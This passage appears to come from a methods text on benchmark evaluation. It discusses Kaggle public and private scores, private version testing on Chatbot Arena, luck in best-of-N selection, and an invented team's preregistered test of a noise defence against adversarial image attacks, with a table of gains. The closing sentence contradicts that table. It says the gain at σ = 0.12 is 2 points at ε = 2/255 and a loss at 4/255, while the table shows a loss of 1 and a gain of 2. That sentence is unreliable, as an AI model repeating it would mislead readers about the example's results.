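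Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one part of the test data and a hidden part decides the winner. The two scores usually agreed closely, typically to within 1 percentage point of accuracy even among the top tenth of entries. The clearest exceptions were competitions with unusual test data, such as a public set of 90 examples or recordings from only seven people. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that about 60% of hyperparameter searches showed no sign of having favoured settings that did worse on new data.

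Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies could test many versions there privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this.

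These findings are compatible. At 95% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.22 points, so the best of 1,000 equally good classifiers would exceed its true accuracy by only about 0.7 points on average if their errors were independent. That is too little to disturb a ranking with a wide range of accuracies. On Chatbot Arena, each of the two scores had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that precision, the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 21 points from luck, enough to pass several competitors.

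None of these studies tested robustness settings, and they are relevant to the invented team's problem only because they involve luck in the choice of test images. Robustness tests often use only 1,000 images, and at 50% robust accuracy the standard error is 1.58 points, seven times the figure above. Suppose earlier papers compared four equally good noise scales on the same 1,000 images and recommended the winner. Its score would be about 1.6 points too high on average. If half of the variance in that error came from the images, a new team that froze the recommended noise scale before testing it on those images would still get a score about 0.8 points too high on average. Private testing of many versions could add to this excess, but the freeze rules that out for the team's own runs.

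The reassuring results do not cover defences tailored to a familiar attack, which are partly why Croce and colleagues invite adaptive attacks. New images cannot reveal this tailoring, because a defence that exploits a weakness in the attack will probably do so on any image. The team therefore needs a new attack to detect it, as well as new images to check whether the original result depended on a lucky choice of images.

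### One result is still a noisy draw

In an earlier example, the noise defence's true gain was 4 points on the large convolutional network at σ = 0.12 and ε = 8/255. If the team freezes this configuration and tests one pair of networks on 1,000 images, the measured gain will fall between 0.9 and 7.1 points 95% of the time.

With the full plan's five pairs, this defence would meet the criterion for success only about 57% of the time, even if training added no variation. Nearly all the other results would be inconclusive. Two teams that followed the plan correctly but used different images would reach different verdicts about half the time. Using ten pairs, which would take all 10,000 test images, would raise the chance of success to about 94%.

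Frozen results that pass a significance test are also too high on average. Suppose a different defence truly gains 1 point. The measured gain in a single comparison must be at least 2.6 points to be significant at the 5% level, which happens about 16% of the time. These significant results average 3.4 points, so a reader who sees only them will believe in a gain more than three times the real one, even though nobody chose a setting after seeing the scores. Repeating the frozen test on new images with new networks, and reporting the new result whatever it is, gives an estimate without this excess.

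### One noise scale and one budget

Even an exact result would apply only to the configuration the team tested. The table extends the invented example to other perturbation budgets. Each entry is the true gain in robust accuracy, in points.

| Noise scale σ | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | +0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.12 | −1 | +2 | **+4** |
| 0.25 | −5 | −1 | +2 |
| 0.50 | −14 | −8 | −3 |

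The team measures the entry in bold. The team's registered claim is true, but the defence does harm in half of the table's entries, including at the team's own noise scale when the attacker has the smallest budget.

The frozen result gives some information about smaller budgets. Every change an attacker may make at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so true robust accuracy cannot be lower at the smaller budget. If the defended network is right on 54% of images at 8/255, it is right on at least 54% at 2/255. But the difference between two networks can change in size or reverse. The undefended network might have 50% at 8/255 and 80% at 2/255, while the defended one has 54% and 79%.

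The same problem arises when images change for reasons other than an attack. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that one model's advantage over another may disappear when the change is only slightly stronger.

Researchers can omit these limits when they summarise their work, even if the registration states them. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they studied drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. The invented team should therefore put the architecture, σ, ε and the attack into its headline claim. It can also register a few neighbouring configurations as secondary tests. Attacking the same networks at ε = 2/255 and 4/255 requires no new training, and would show that the gain shrinks to 2 points at 2/255 and becomes a loss at 4/255.
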